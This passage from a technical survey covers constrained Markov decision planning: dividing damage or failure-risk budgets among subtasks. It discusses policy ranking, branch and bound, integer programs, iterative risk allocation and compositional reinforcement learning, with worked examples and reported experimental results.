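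*Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) proves that the problem is just as hard for a single MDP. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, and deciding whether one exists is a classic NP-hard problem. Suppose an agent starts at home and has a small fixed chance of stopping after each step. A deterministic policy picks one road out of each town, so the agent either keeps repeating the same loop through home or never comes back. Shorter loops bring it home more often. The problem is to minimise the expected number of visits home, while requiring at least as many as a loop through all N towns would give. This rules out never coming back, and a policy meets the requirement with equality only if its loop passes through every town. The argument doesn't apply to randomised policies, which could reach the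 same number by mixing short loops with routes that never return home.

We can easily find a deterministic plan that fits one budget by minimising damage and ignoring time, but even finding such a plan is NP-hard when there are two budgets.

### Ranking the policies at the best price

*An Anytime Algorithm for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2021) closes the gap in two stages. The first finds the best Lagrange multiplier λ, as in the Lagrangian methods. The second holds λ fixed and goes through the deterministic policies in increasing order of their Lagrangian value, T(π) + λ(D(π) − Δ), recording the fastest policy found so far that stays within the budget.

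For Δ = 3 the best price is 3.75, and the ranking begins like this:

| Damage of A and B | Minutes | Total damage | Lagrangian value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 35 | 4 | 38.75 | over the budget |
| 0 and 0 | 50 | 0 | 38.75 | best so far |
| 2 and 4 | 31 | 6 | 42.25 | over the budget |
| 2 and 0 | 46 | 2 | 42.25 | best so far |
| 0 and 2 | 47 | 2 | 43.25 | slower than 46 |
| 2 and 2 | 43 | 4 | 46.75 | stop |

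The search can stop at the sixth plan. Every remaining plan has a Lagrangian value of at least 46.75, and a plan within the budget never takes less time than its Lagrangian value. So no remaining plan within the budget can beat 46 minutes.

The algorithm can rank policies without listing them all. After finding the lowest-cost policy, it makes copies of the problem, removes actions from certain states so that the policies already found are no longer possible, and solves the copies with ordinary heuristic search. In the two-part plan, the runner-up to "0 and 4" either uses a different sub-policy for A, or keeps A's and uses a different one for B. The algorithm solves both cases and takes the lower-cost result as the next plan.

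The method is "anytime": it can be stopped early and still give the best plan found so far, with a bound on how far that plan is from the optimum. It works well if the best price already gives nearly the right answer. Otherwise it may have to rank a very large number of policies, especially when the plan has many similar parts. For example, with ten copies of part B and a budget of 22, each copy's fast and slow sub-policies tie at a price of 3.75, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans have the same Lagrangian value of 217.5. The best deterministic plan takes 222 minutes and uses the 27-minute sub-policy in one copy, so the search must rank all 1,024 tied plans before reaching it. With twenty copies, more than a million plans tie.

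Schmalz and Trevizan sort problems by how much Lagrange multipliers help in solving them. A problem is trivial if the best policy without any limits already meets them. It is linearisable if, for some set of multipliers, the policy with the lowest weighted cost meets the limits, even if that policy isn't the best one that does. They call the remaining problems interesting. Every solvable problem with a single budget is at least linearisable, because a large enough multiplier makes the budgeted cost outweigh everything else. With several budgets, the first stage may end without a usable plan, and the second then has to search a long list for one. If no such plan exists, the second stage has to go through every policy that reaches the goal to establish this. On a small block-stacking problem with impossible limits, it had gone through 3,000 policies after half an hour, while a method based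 on integer programming showed within a second that the problem was impossible.

### A plan with two levels

Ranking whole policies makes no use of the plan's division into parts. Hong and Williams built their hierarchical constrained SSP to do so. The model consists of:

- **events**, notable points in the plan such as arriving at door 1, including a start event and an end event;
- **choices** attached to events, each with finitely many options, such as which door to try next;
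- **transition probabilities** between events, which depend on the option chosen and cover chance outcomes such as a locked door;
- **activities**, each of which connects two events and has its own states, actions, transition probabilities, costs and goals;
- **constraints**, each of which lists the activities it covers, the secondary cost that counts in each, and a bound.

A solution has two levels. The procedural policy fixes an option for every choice, and each activity it calls for gets a deterministic sub-policy. The planner minimises expected total time, weighting each activity's time by its execution likelihood. It must also satisfy the likelihood-weighted bound set out earlier for each constraint.

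If the planner fixes a budget share for every activity, each activity becomes a separate constrained SSP. The upper level is also a constrained SSP, with events as states and options as actions. An option's costs are then the time and damage the planner has calculated for the activity it starts. Hong and Williams therefore use the policy-ranking algorithm on both levels. The planner still has to find the right shares, and it can't try them all because a share can be any number in a range.

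### Branch and bound over boxes of shares

Hong and Williams use branch and bound to search over ranges of shares. A "box" consists of one range for each activity. In the first box, each range runs from zero to the budget divided by the activity's smallest possible likelihood, which covers every share worth considering. The algorithm calculates a lower and an upper bound for each box. It then halves the box with the smallest lower bound along its longest side and calculates bounds for the halves. It discards any box whose lower bound is no better than the best plan found so far.

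For each activity, both bounds use the fastest sub-policy whose damage lies within the activity's range. For the lower bound, the upper level counts that sub-policy's time but only the damage at the bottom of the range, so the bound never exceeds the time of any plan in the box that fits the budget. For the upper bound, the upper level counts the sub-policies' actual damage. If the total fits the budget, the result is a usable plan.

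For the two-part plan with Δ = 4, the first box lets both parts do anything from 0 to 4 units of damage. Both take their fastest sub-policies, which gives a lower bound of 14 + 15 = 29 minutes. Their real damage is 8, so the box gives no usable plan yet. Here are some of the boxes that follow:

| Range for A | Range for B | Lower bound | Real damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 29 | 8 | split |
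| 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 31 | 6 | split |
| 3 to 4 | 2 to 4 | none | none | discard, since the damage is at least 5 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 43 | 4 | plan of 43 minutes |
| 0 to 1 | 2 to 4 | 35 | 4 | plan of 35 minutes |
| 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 | 31 | 6 | split |
| 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 4 | none | none | discard, since A has no such sub-policy |

The box from 0 to 2 for both parts contains the equal split, and its best plan is the 43-minute one where the greedy rule with 2-unit lots got stuck. Branch and bound keeps searching because other boxes have a lower bound of 31 minutes and so might contain a better plan. The box in which A gets at most 1 unit and B gets between 2 and 4 yields the 35-minute plan. To prove that this plan is the best, the search must then eliminate the remaining boxes with a bound of 31, which brings the total to 17 boxes. Listing the nine combinations of sub-policies would have been quicker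 here, but in a real problem each activity has far too many sub-policies to list.

### When the bounds meet

Hong and Williams prove that the search gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in a finite number of steps, provided the planner solves every activity exactly when calculating lower bounds. There are finitely many deterministic plans, and each corresponds to one point in the space of shares. Once a box is small enough, it holds at most one of these points. The lower and upper bounds then agree if the plan at that point is usable, and the algorithm can discard the box if it isn't.

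Solving every activity exactly means running the ranking to the end each time, which can take too long. The parameter l sets the number of ranking steps per activity. At l = 0, the planner uses only the results of the price search and loses the guarantee. For example, with a share of 2, B's fastest deterministic sub-policy takes 27 minutes, but the price search gives a lower bound of 22.5, the average time when a coin toss decides between the other two sub-policies. Cutting the box into ever smaller pieces around 2 never closes this 4.5-minute gap.

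The lower bound also seems to need an assumption about where activities end. The algorithm plans the activities in order and starts each one where the sub-policy chosen for the previous one ends. Suppose A's 16-minute sub-policy ended at a side door, from which B takes 10 minutes longer. In the box from 0 to 2 for A and from 2 to 4 for B, the algorithm would choose that sub-policy because it is the fastest for A. It would then report a lower bound of 16 + 25 = 41 minutes, although the box contains the 35-minute plan. The bound is valid if every sub-policy for an activity ends in the same place. Hong and Williams set up their test roughly this way, with activities that run from one landmark to the next.

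### The evacuation test

The test is the escape from the six-room building, with one limit on damage. As a baseline, Hong and Williams merged the rooms into a single problem with 18,644 states and solved it exactly as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. They ran their own method with l = 0, so without the guarantee, and recorded its best plan after 10%, 20% and 50% of the baseline's running time. The gaps below show how much slower these plans were than the optimum:

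| Damage limit Δ | Optimal escape time | Baseline, seconds | Gap at 10% | Gap at 20% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145.71 | 404.95 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 145.64 | 203.35 | no plan | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 145.11 | 211.27 | no plan | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 144.70 | 127.31 | no plan | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 5 | 143.48 | 143.48 | no plan | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| 8 | 142.68 | 135.75 | no plan | 1.74% | 0.45% |
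| 10 | 142.18 | 336.44 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

(The baseline's running time for Δ = 5 equals the escape time to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.)

At 20% of the baseline's time, the method had a usable plan in all seven cases. Four of the plans were within 0.1% of the optimum, and the largest gap was 1.74%. In their summary, Hong and Williams report better results than their table shows, with five cases within 0.1% and a largest gap of 1.19%.

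Even a gap of 1.74% is less impressive than it sounds, because the damage limit has little effect on escape time in this building. Raising the limit from 0.01 to 10 shortens the best escape by only about 2.4%. With a limit of 8, the plan found at the 20% mark takes about 145.2, slightly longer than the best plan for a limit of 1. The plan found for a limit of 5 also takes slightly longer than the limit-1 plan. In both cases the method had quickly found a safe route but had made almost no use of the extra budget. With more time, it did better at the limit of 8.

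The speed is more convincing. The first usable plan took between 21 and 40 seconds on a laptop, with the method written in Python and the baseline running on Gurobi, a commercial solver. In a building fire, getting a safe plan early may matter more than getting a slightly better one later. But the baseline time includes proving that its plan is optimal, which the new method didn't have to do. Hong and Williams also didn't compare their method with policy ranking on the merged problem, so it's unclear how much of the speed comes from dividing the budget.

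One building with one constraint can't show how the method scales. The box has one side for each activity under each constraint. With 20 activities and one constraint, halving every side once produces about a million boxes, and a second constraint on the same activities raises this to about a trillion. Good bounds let the search skip most of them, but bounds tend to be loose while the boxes are large. *Risk-bounded Programming using Constrained, Hierarchical, Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hong, 2023) extends the approach into a planner called Zeppelin, which came within 1.6% of the optimum in a practical application.

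### One large program instead of a search over splits

The mixed-integer baseline doesn't search over splits at all. It decides every sub-policy at once, and the split is simply whatever each part spends in the solution. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, introduced this type of program for discounted problems. It takes the linear program over occupation measures and adds a variable z(s, a) for each state and action, which is 1 if the policy may use that action and 0 if not:

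Σ z(s, a) ≤ 1 for each state s, summed over its actions, and x(s, a) ≤ M z(s, a).

The first condition permits one action per state. The second forces the expected count x(s, a) to zero for every other action. M is a constant large enough not to restrict the action the policy uses. In their earlier work on rovers, Dolgov and Durfee used integer variables for equipment, because a rover either carries a camera or doesn't, regardless of how often it uses the camera.

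M is harder to choose in an SSP than in a discounted problem, where the expected number of visits to a state has an easy upper limit. In an SSP, the linear program that should provide M can send unlimited flow round a loop that never reaches the goal. An M that is too small may exclude the best policy or make the problem appear to have no solution when it has one. An M that is too large causes rounding errors. If a solver treats 0.000001 as zero and M is a million, an action that is supposedly ruled out could still happen once per run.

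Schmalz and Trevizan prove that M never has to exceed (1/p)ⁿ for a deterministic policy that reaches the goal, where p is the smallest positive transition probability and n is the number of non-goal states. For the stuck door, with one non-goal state and p = 1/2, this bound is 2, which equals the expected number of pushes. With 20 non-goal states and p = 0.1, it is 10²⁰, which is useless in practice. They therefore start with a small M and increase it until the program finds a policy, whose cost gives a large enough M for a final run. If no policy fits the limits, the increases never end. One can also avoid M entirely by using a constraint, supported by common solvers, that at most one variable in a group may be nonzero.

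Their algorithm, i²-dual-det, builds this program gradually, as i-dual does for randomised policies. The table shows how many of 30 runs each method finished within half an hour, with the average time for the finished runs:

| Problem | Full program | Policy ranking | i²-dual-det |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone rescue on a 5 × 5 grid, one fuel limit | 0 | 30 (229 s) | 0 |
| Stacking explosive blocks, at most 0.2 destroyed on average | 0 | 30 (0.2 s) | 30 (1.6 s) |
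| The same blocks, at most 0.17 destroyed | 0 | 30 (839 s) | 30 (17 s) |
| Printer with one unreliable component, limits on cost and failure | 0 | 0 | 30 (17 s) |
| Car with flat tyres, four limits on buying spares | 30 (583 s) | 0 | 30 (45 s) |
| One elevator, limits on each passenger's waiting and travel time | 30 (10 s) | 10 (14 s) | 30 (69 s) |

The two rows on explosive blocks differ only in the limit, and tightening it from 0.2 to 0.17 made policy ranking about 4,000 times slower. This arrangement of blocks is the only one in the tests with a duality gap. In the printer and tyre problems, policy ranking had to go through many policies that broke the limits. Policy ranking does better when Lagrange multipliers give nearly the right answer, as in the drone problem, where i²-dual-det does not benefit from the simple constraint. Nobody can be sure in advance which kind of problem they have,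 although having a single budget suggests that ranking will do well.

### Rounding the targets instead of the budget

The deterministic problem includes the knapsack problem as a special case, so a planner can use the standard knapsack trick of rounding the numbers to leave far fewer combinations. But rounding the damage down can lead the planner to exceed the budget Δ. Suppose Δ = 3 and the planner rounds all damage down to a multiple of 4. The equal split then appears to do no damage, and the planner chooses it because it takes 43 minutes, but it actually does 4 units of damage.

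The algorithm in McMahan (2024), *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, finds the smallest cost that achieves a given value, rather than the best value within a budget. In the two-part plan, finishing within 50 minutes requires no damage, within 46 minutes requires 2 units, and within 35 minutes requires 4 units. The shortest time achievable with a budget of Δ = 3 is therefore 46 minutes. If the planner rounds times down to multiples of 5, the 46-minute and 47-minute plans both count as 45 minutes, so it may pick the slower one. It still counts damage exactly, so it can't exceed the budget.

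Within an MDP, the agent carries a target value v from state to state. When it takes an action with reward r, it sets a new target for each possible next state s′ such that

r + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v.

This divides value among next states, just as Boutilier and Lu divide a cost budget. Finding the best set of targets is as hard as a knapsack problem. McMahan's algorithm chooses the targets one next state at a time and rounds the running total after each choice.

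The resulting policy respects the budget, and its value is at most ε below that of the best deterministic policy. For H steps, S states, A actions and rewards of at most R, the running time is on the order of

H⁷ S⁵ A R³ / ε³.

This running time is polynomial as long as the rewards aren't enormous, a result that settled a question open for nearly 25 years. The algorithm is still too slow to be practical. With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed error of 1, the formula gives 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or nearly 13 years at a billion per second. McMahan notes that another way of rounding gives a quadratic speed-up, and leaves open whether a fundamentally faster scheme exists.

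McMahan's policies are deterministic in a looser sense than Dolgov and Durfee's. The action may depend on the current target as well as the state, and the target depends on what has happened so far. Random events during a run can then replace a coin flip, as in the earlier plan that used B's fast sub-policy only on runs where A had done no damage. The policy itself makes no random choices, so an investigator could reconstruct every decision afterwards. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept such a rule.

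The 2024 scheme also covers bounds that must hold on every run, or at every moment of every run. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, had already studied bounds that must hold at every moment, and relaxed the budget slightly to get an efficient algorithm. With one constraint, the 2024 scheme doesn't need this relaxation.

With several constraints, an efficient algorithm has to allow some overspending, because even finding a deterministic policy that meets two budgets is NP-hard. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lets the policy exceed each budget by up to ε and guarantees at least the value of the best policy that stays within them. The algorithm carries a budget for each constraint, divides it among the next states, and rounds the shares. Its running time is polynomial only for a fixed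 number of constraints, because each additional one multiplies the time by a factor that grows with the number of steps and states and with the precision required.

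## Dividing an allowed probability of failure

The operator of a robot in a burning building may care less about average damage than about whether the robot gets out. The budget is then a limit on the probability of failure, such as 5% over the whole escape. If failure ends the run, this is a budget on expected cost, with failure costing 1, so all the methods described so far apply.

The calculation changes if the run can continue after a failure. In *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, Alyassi and Khonji (2023) plan for a self-driving car, where each state s has a probability r(s) of failure, such as a collision. They bound the probability of at least one failure, so they must not count later failures in the same run. Their flow equations therefore track only the runs that haven't failed yet, removing a fraction r(s) of the flow at each state. The total removed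 is the exact probability of failure. A second flow, with nothing removed, measures the plan's performance. Both flows must use the same actions; otherwise a solver could combine the performance of a fast plan with the risk of a cautious one. Alyassi and Khonji enforce this with a 0-or-1 variable for each action, as in the integer programs for deterministic policies.

An operator may also want to limit the chance that a running total gets too large, for example to a 5% chance of more than 8 units of damage. Keeping the average damage to at most 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 units guarantees this, but it also excludes safe plans, such as one that does exactly 7 units on every run. To enforce the limit exactly, the planner can add the damage so far to the state and treat going over 8 as a failure like any other. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially, so Alyassi and Khonji round each step's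 cost up to a multiple of a small unit. With 20 steps and a tolerance of 10%, about 4,000 totals remain, and the guarantee weakens slightly, to a 5% chance of more than 8.8 units.

### Five rooms in a row

Suppose the robot has to cross five rooms in sequence with at most a 5% chance of failure overall. The simplest approach is to add up the rooms' failure probabilities and keep the sum at or below 5%, which allows 1% per room. This is safe because of the union bound, also called Boole's inequality:

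Pr(A or B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B).

The union bound holds however the failures are related, but it usually overstates the total. If the rooms are independent, the robot succeeds with probability 0.99⁵ = 0.951, so it fails only 4.9% of the time. Solving (1 − δ)⁵ = 0.95 gives the exact allowance per room:

δ = 1 − 0.95^(1/5) ≈ 1.02%.

The difference comes from the execution likelihoods. The robot enters each room only if it survives the earlier ones, so the likelihood is 1 for the first room, 0.99 for the second, about 0.98 for the third, and so on. Weighting each room's 1% by its likelihood gives 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0.96 = 4.9%, while the union bound treats every likelihood as 1 and gives 5%.

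Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, work out how much the sum can overstate the true probability of failure. If no two failures can happen in the same run, the sum is exact. If a single event causes every failure, the true probability is the sum divided by the number of parts, which would be 1% instead of 5% for the five rooms. If failures are independent, the overstatement is on the order of Δ², so a bound of 1% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.99%. The overstatement matters more for large budgets. If the robot may fail half the time, the union bound allows a 10% chance of failure per room, while multiplying the rooms' probabilities of success allows 12.9%.

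### Turning risk into safety margins

Planners need the union bound mainly for vehicles that move through continuous space while wind or currents push them off course. An error at one moment carries over to the next, so the failures aren't independent and planners can't just multiply the probabilities of success at each step. The exact probability of staying clear of every obstacle at every step is an integral over many dimensions, with no closed formula.

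The union bound replaces this integral with many simple questions, each about the chance of crossing one boundary at one time step. If the position error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a share δ of the risk translates into a safety margin of

m(δ) = σ z(δ),

where z(δ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability δ. The margin is 3.09σ for a share of 0.1%, 2.33σ for 1% and 1.64σ for 5%. Once the planner has fixed the shares, an ordinary path planner can do the rest by keeping the intended path outside the margins.

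Each increase in a share of the risk narrows the margin by less than the previous equal increase. Raising a share from 0.1% to 1% narrows the margin by 0.76σ, while raising it again to 1.9% narrows it by only 0.25σ. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams use this property to prove that the lowest achievable cost is a convex function of the shares. The proof requires linear dynamics, normally distributed errors, a convex cost and an overall bound of at most 50%. Under these conditions, a split that is better than all similar splits is also the best overall.

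### Moving unused risk to where it helps

An equal split wastes some of the allowed risk on steps where the vehicle is far from any obstacle. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, compare the problem to driving a racing car with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. A good driver passes close to the wall at a corner, where this shortens the path, and keeps well away from it on a straight, where driving closer gains nothing.

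Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, works as follows:

1. Give every part an equal share of the allowed risk, and plan with those shares.
2. Find the parts whose limit doesn't bind, meaning that they fail less often than their share allows. Reduce each of these shares part of the way towards the part's actual failure probability.
3. Divide the freed risk equally among the parts whose limit does bind, and plan again.
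4. Repeat until the plan hardly improves or no part has unused risk.

In their version the parts are time steps, but the rule works the same way for rooms. Suppose that in three of the five rooms the fastest path fails only 0.2% of the time, while in the other two the robot could always save time by taking more risk. If each round removes half the unused risk, the shares develop like this:

| Round | Each of the three easy rooms | Each of the two hazardous rooms |
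|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Limit after many rounds | 0.2% | 2.2% |

No round can make the plan worse. The algorithm removes only risk that the current plan wasn't using, so that plan remains possible, and giving other parts a larger share only adds options. But the algorithm stops once every part uses its full share, even if one part gains far more from its share than another. In the two-part plan, suppose the damage figures are percentages of risk and Δ is 4%. At the equal split, A and B both use their full 2%, so the algorithm stops immediately at 43 minutes and misses the 35-minute plan.

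This weakness mattered little in Ono and Williams's tests on 237 random control problems with a 5% risk bound. They compared their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, with two versions of the subgradient method, which adjusts the shares according to their marginal value. Iterative risk allocation reached an average cost of 0.0906 in a third of a second. The subgradient versions reached 0.0957 and 0.0978 after 300 steps, which took about half a minute. In the few cases where iterative risk allocation did worse, the difference was less than 0.01. Plans from iterative risk allocation failed 3.8% of the time, so the union bound left about a quarter of the permitted risk unused. This is probably because a vehicle that has drifted over a boundary at one step is often still over it at the next, and the bound counts both.

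### How much better than an equal split?

The cleanest comparison with an equal split comes from Ono, Williams and Blackmore. In 100 simulated problems, a vehicle had ten time steps to get past a randomly placed obstacle, with at most a 1% chance of failure. Their planner finds the shares with a general convex solver instead of the iterative rule. It uses branch and bound to decide on which side to pass the obstacle, since that choice makes the problem non-convex. The cost measures how hard the vehicle has to steer and accelerate:

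| Split | Average cost | Actual failure probability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.726 | 0.022% | 0.42 |
| Optimised, planned without feedback | 0.672 | 0.95% | 25.0 |
| Optimised, planned with feedback | 0.666 | 0.96% | 54.8 |

Optimising the split reduced the cost in all 100 problems, by 7% to 8% on average. The gain was modest, even though the equal split used only about 2% of the permitted risk, because margins shrink slowly as risk grows. Increasing a share tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, narrows the margin by only a quarter.

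The 2008 papers report much larger gains, but over a cruder method called ellipsoidal relaxation. In one test, an underwater vehicle had to stay as close as possible to the seabed of Monterey Bay with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. Iterative risk allocation reduced the vehicle's average height above the seabed by 44% compared with ellipsoidal relaxation, whose plans failed less than 0.001% of the time, far below the limit. The gain comes from both a better split and a tighter bound, so it doesn't show how much the split alone contributes.

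*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) later applied the two-stage approach to a related control problem, in which the controller also shapes how far the vehicle's position is likely to spread. It notes that several earlier methods for this problem had assumed constant shares.

### A market for risk

A planner can also penalize risk, as the Lagrangian methods do for damage, but a fixed penalty doesn't reliably control the probability of failure. When Ono and colleagues tested a planner with a failure penalty of 10, the failure probability ranged from 9.6% to 100% depending on where the obstacle was. In some cases the optimal plan was to drive straight through the obstacle. With a penalty of 100, the probability still ranged from 0.9% to 12%.

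*Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* presents market-based iterative risk allocation for several agents that share one limit on the probability of failure. Each agent plans on its own and chooses how much risk to take at the current price, and the method adjusts the price until the agents' total risk fits the bound. Tâtonnement is the economists' term for finding a market price by trial and error. Williams and Ono (2011), in *Decentralized Chance-Constrained Finite-Horizon Optimal Control for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the method as a dual decomposition, which separates the agents' problems by price as Lagrangian methods do. The method suits risk well because safety margins change smoothly. If each agent's demand for risk also changes smoothly with the price, the total can match the bound exactly, without the ties that required a coin toss in the two-part plan.

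### Success requirements for subtasks that have to be learned

These methods assume that the planner can calculate how likely each part is to fail. If a robot has to learn to cross each room by trial and error, nobody knows in advance what success rate it can reach. In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) turn a required overall success rate into a minimum success rate for each subtask. They train a policy for each subtask separately and revise the minimum rates when a policy falls short.

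The requirements come from a small high-level model. Its states are essentially the junctions between rooms, and each action is a subtask c, such as crossing a particular room. With probability p(c) the subtask succeeds and leads to the next junction. Otherwise the whole run fails. Neary and colleagues look for the least demanding requirements that still allow an overall success rate of 0.95:

minimise Σ p(c), subject to

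- **flow:** for each junction s, Σ x(s, c) over the subtasks available there equals the sum of x(s′, c′) p(c′) over the subtasks c′ that lead to s, plus 1 if s is the start;
- **overall success:** the sum of x(s′, c′) p(c′) over the subtasks that lead to the goal is at least 0.95;
- **valid values:** x(s, c) ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ p(c) ≤ 1.

This is the linear program over occupation measures, except that the success probabilities are now unknowns too, so the program multiplies unknowns by each other. It is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either x or p when the other is fixed. It isn't convex, but the high-level model is small enough for a commercial solver to find the global optimum.

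For five rooms in a row, the product of the five success rates must be at least 0.95. Their sum is smallest when all five are equal, so each room needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/5) ≈ 0.990, which corresponds to the exact failure allowance of 1.02% given earlier. A room off the chosen route has a required success rate of zero and needs no training.

After each round of training, Neary and colleagues estimate the success rate of the subtask they have just trained and solve the program again, now minimising the total gap between the requirements and the rates achieved so far. Each requirement must be at least the rate its subtask already achieves, and can't exceed that rate once the subtask has used up its training allowance. As in iterative risk allocation, unused risk moves to the parts that need it. For example, if three of the five rooms reach 99.8%, the other two need only 97.8% each.

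### The labyrinth experiment

The main test is a simulated labyrinth with 1,600 states, where each action goes wrong 10% of the time and touching lava ends the run in failure. The robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.95 and has twelve subtasks it can learn.

The program first chose the shortest route, which consists of four subtasks and passes through the lava rooms. After 600,000 training steps, it required a success rate of 0.97 from two of the subtasks and nearly 1 from the others. But crossing the upper lava room reached only 0.88 after its full allowance of 500,000 steps, so this route could no longer meet the overall requirement. The program switched to a route of five subtasks that avoids the lava. It required 0.99 from each, the same equal split as in the five-room example. These subtasks met their requirements, and the overall success rate rose above 0.95. The run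 took about 1.5 million training steps, or 25 minutes on a laptop.

A single policy trained on the whole labyrinth needed about 30 million steps. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because their method is given the start and end of each subtask in advance. Their method also spent a third of its training on a room that isn't on the final route. The initial requirements don't reflect how hard each subtask is, so the lava room's difficulty became apparent only through training.

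The extended paper, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, repeats the test with a robot that sees only an image of its immediate surroundings. The lava subtask reached 0.94, but the predicted success rate for the whole route was only 0.91, and the program again switched to the longer route. In a third version, the robot had to roll a ball through the labyrinth. The method met the requirement after 450,000 steps, while a single policy still failed after more than 13 million.

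### What the guarantee assumes

Neary and colleagues prove that if every subtask meets its requirement, the whole system succeeds at least as often as the high-level model predicts. Each subtask must reach its required success rate within a time limit from every permitted entry state, however the robot got there, so the proof doesn't need to assume that the rooms are independent. The subtasks' exit and entry states must also match, as described earlier. The robot or some outside mechanism must recognise when a subtask is finished, which may be difficult if the robot can't observe its full state.

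In their experiments, Neary and colleagues verified the first condition only approximately. They estimated each success rate from 300 runs with randomly chosen entry states, which measures the average over entry states, while the theorem requires the rate from the worst one. The sample is also small for such strict requirements. If 297 of 300 runs succeed, one can be 95% confident only that the true average is above about 97%, below the required 99%. The measured success of the whole system closely matched the predictions, so the estimates were good enough to choose a route, but they don't prove that the system meets the 95% requirement.

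The theorem covers subtasks that run one after another. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning for Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems* (Lavaei, Perez and colleagues, 2022) studies parts that run at the same time and affect one another, such as neighbouring rooms that exchange heat. Each part's controller is trained as if its neighbours were opponents who see its action before choosing their own. A controller that succeeds against such opponents also succeeds against ordinary neighbours, so the individual success rates give a lower bound for the whole network. The method is more cautious than it usually needs to be, because real neighbours rarely behave as badly as possible.

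## Spending the budget during execution

Even a perfect division of the budget doesn't determine how much a single run will spend, because spending also depends on chance events, such as a locked door or a customer losing interest. A sub-policy's share may be an average over many possible runs or a limit on its spending in the current run. The planner may also be allowed to change that share during the run. These choices affect how often runs overspend and how well the plan performs.

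### A plan that breaks its own bound

In the 23.5-minute version of the two-part plan, the robot needs B only half the time and may do 4 units of damage on average. If the robot has done 2 units of damage in A and then finds that it needs B, it will do 4 more. The runs without B, which would have kept the average down to 4, are no longer possible. Judged from this point, the plan does 6 units of damage and breaks the bound of 4.

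If the planner replans with the remaining 2 units, B has to use its 27-minute sub-policy instead of the 15-minute one. A planner that always does this needs 16 + ½ × 27 = 29.5 minutes on average. A planner that accounted for the change of plan in advance would keep A harmless and save the whole budget for B, which would take only 27.5 minutes on average.

Such a plan is time-inconsistent. It is optimal at the start, but if the planner applies the same bound again partway through, the rest of the plan may not be optimal or even allowed. Moshe Haviv described this problem for constrained MDPs in 1996. Ordinary MDPs don't have it, because an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches.

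A planner who keeps the original price for damage also avoids the problem. At 1.5 minutes per unit, B's fast sub-policy has the lowest priced cost both before the run and after A. The inconsistency appears only when the planner recalculates the price from the remaining budget.

Sticking to the original plan makes the most sense for a task that recurs often, because the runs without B then actually happen and the average cost across runs matches the plan.

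### Passing the budget forward

When the process reaches a new state, Boutilier and Lu choose the action using the budget that the solution of their budgeted MDP assigned to that state, even if the amount of money left is higher or lower.

In the earlier example where A or B follows an action with equal probability, the best plan for a budget of 3 lets B do 4 units of damage, although only 2 are left after the action. If the planner gave those 2 units to whichever came next, the average time would rise from 22.5 minutes to 26.5.

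The drawback is that actual spending varies widely. Boutilier and Lu simulated their small advertising problem with 1,000 users and a budget of 10 for each. Average spending per user was 10.012, but the standard deviation was 15.24. Spending exceeded 10 for about 33% of users and was at least 15 for 29%.

Much of this variation evens out across users. If they behave independently, the standard deviation of total spending is 15.24 × √1,000 ≈ 482, or 4.8% of the total budget. With only ten such users, it would be 48%. But the optimal policy's expected spending equals the whole budget, so total spending should exceed the budget about half the time, however many users there are. In 30 simulated trials, the policy overspent 13 times. Five trials went over by more than 3%, and the worst by 11.7%.

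### Fixed shares and moving shares

Boutilier and Lu tried two ways of preventing this. One treats each user's share as a limit on actual spending. After every step it subtracts what the advertising cost and chooses the next action as if the remainder were the user's whole budget. The other pools the unspent money and repeats the greedy split at every step, based on the users' current states. In this test, all 1,000 users started in the same state:

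| Total budget | Value, budget met on average | Value, fixed share per user | Value, reallocation at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,210 | 4,106 | 8,579 |
| 2,000 | 10,905 | 4,429 | 11,019 |
| 5,000 | 15,692 | 5,270 | 15,658 |
| 10,000 | 18,110 | 6,329 | 17,942 |

Fixed shares lose between half and two thirds of the value. Even with a budget of 10,000, they earn less than the average-budget policy earns with 1,000. Boutilier and Lu attribute this to how much spending varies between users. The average-budget policy spends much more than 10 on some users, presumably those whom further advertising is most likely to persuade, and little on many others. A fixed share limits spending on the first group and goes partly unused on the second.

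This test may exaggerate how much a hard limit per user has to reduce value. The fixed-share policy takes the first step of a plan that relies on extra money in promising states, but then doesn't provide that money. A policy computed for a strict limit from the start would avoid plans that it couldn't complete within the limit. Boutilier and Lu mention that dynamic programming can find such policies, but didn't include one in the comparison.

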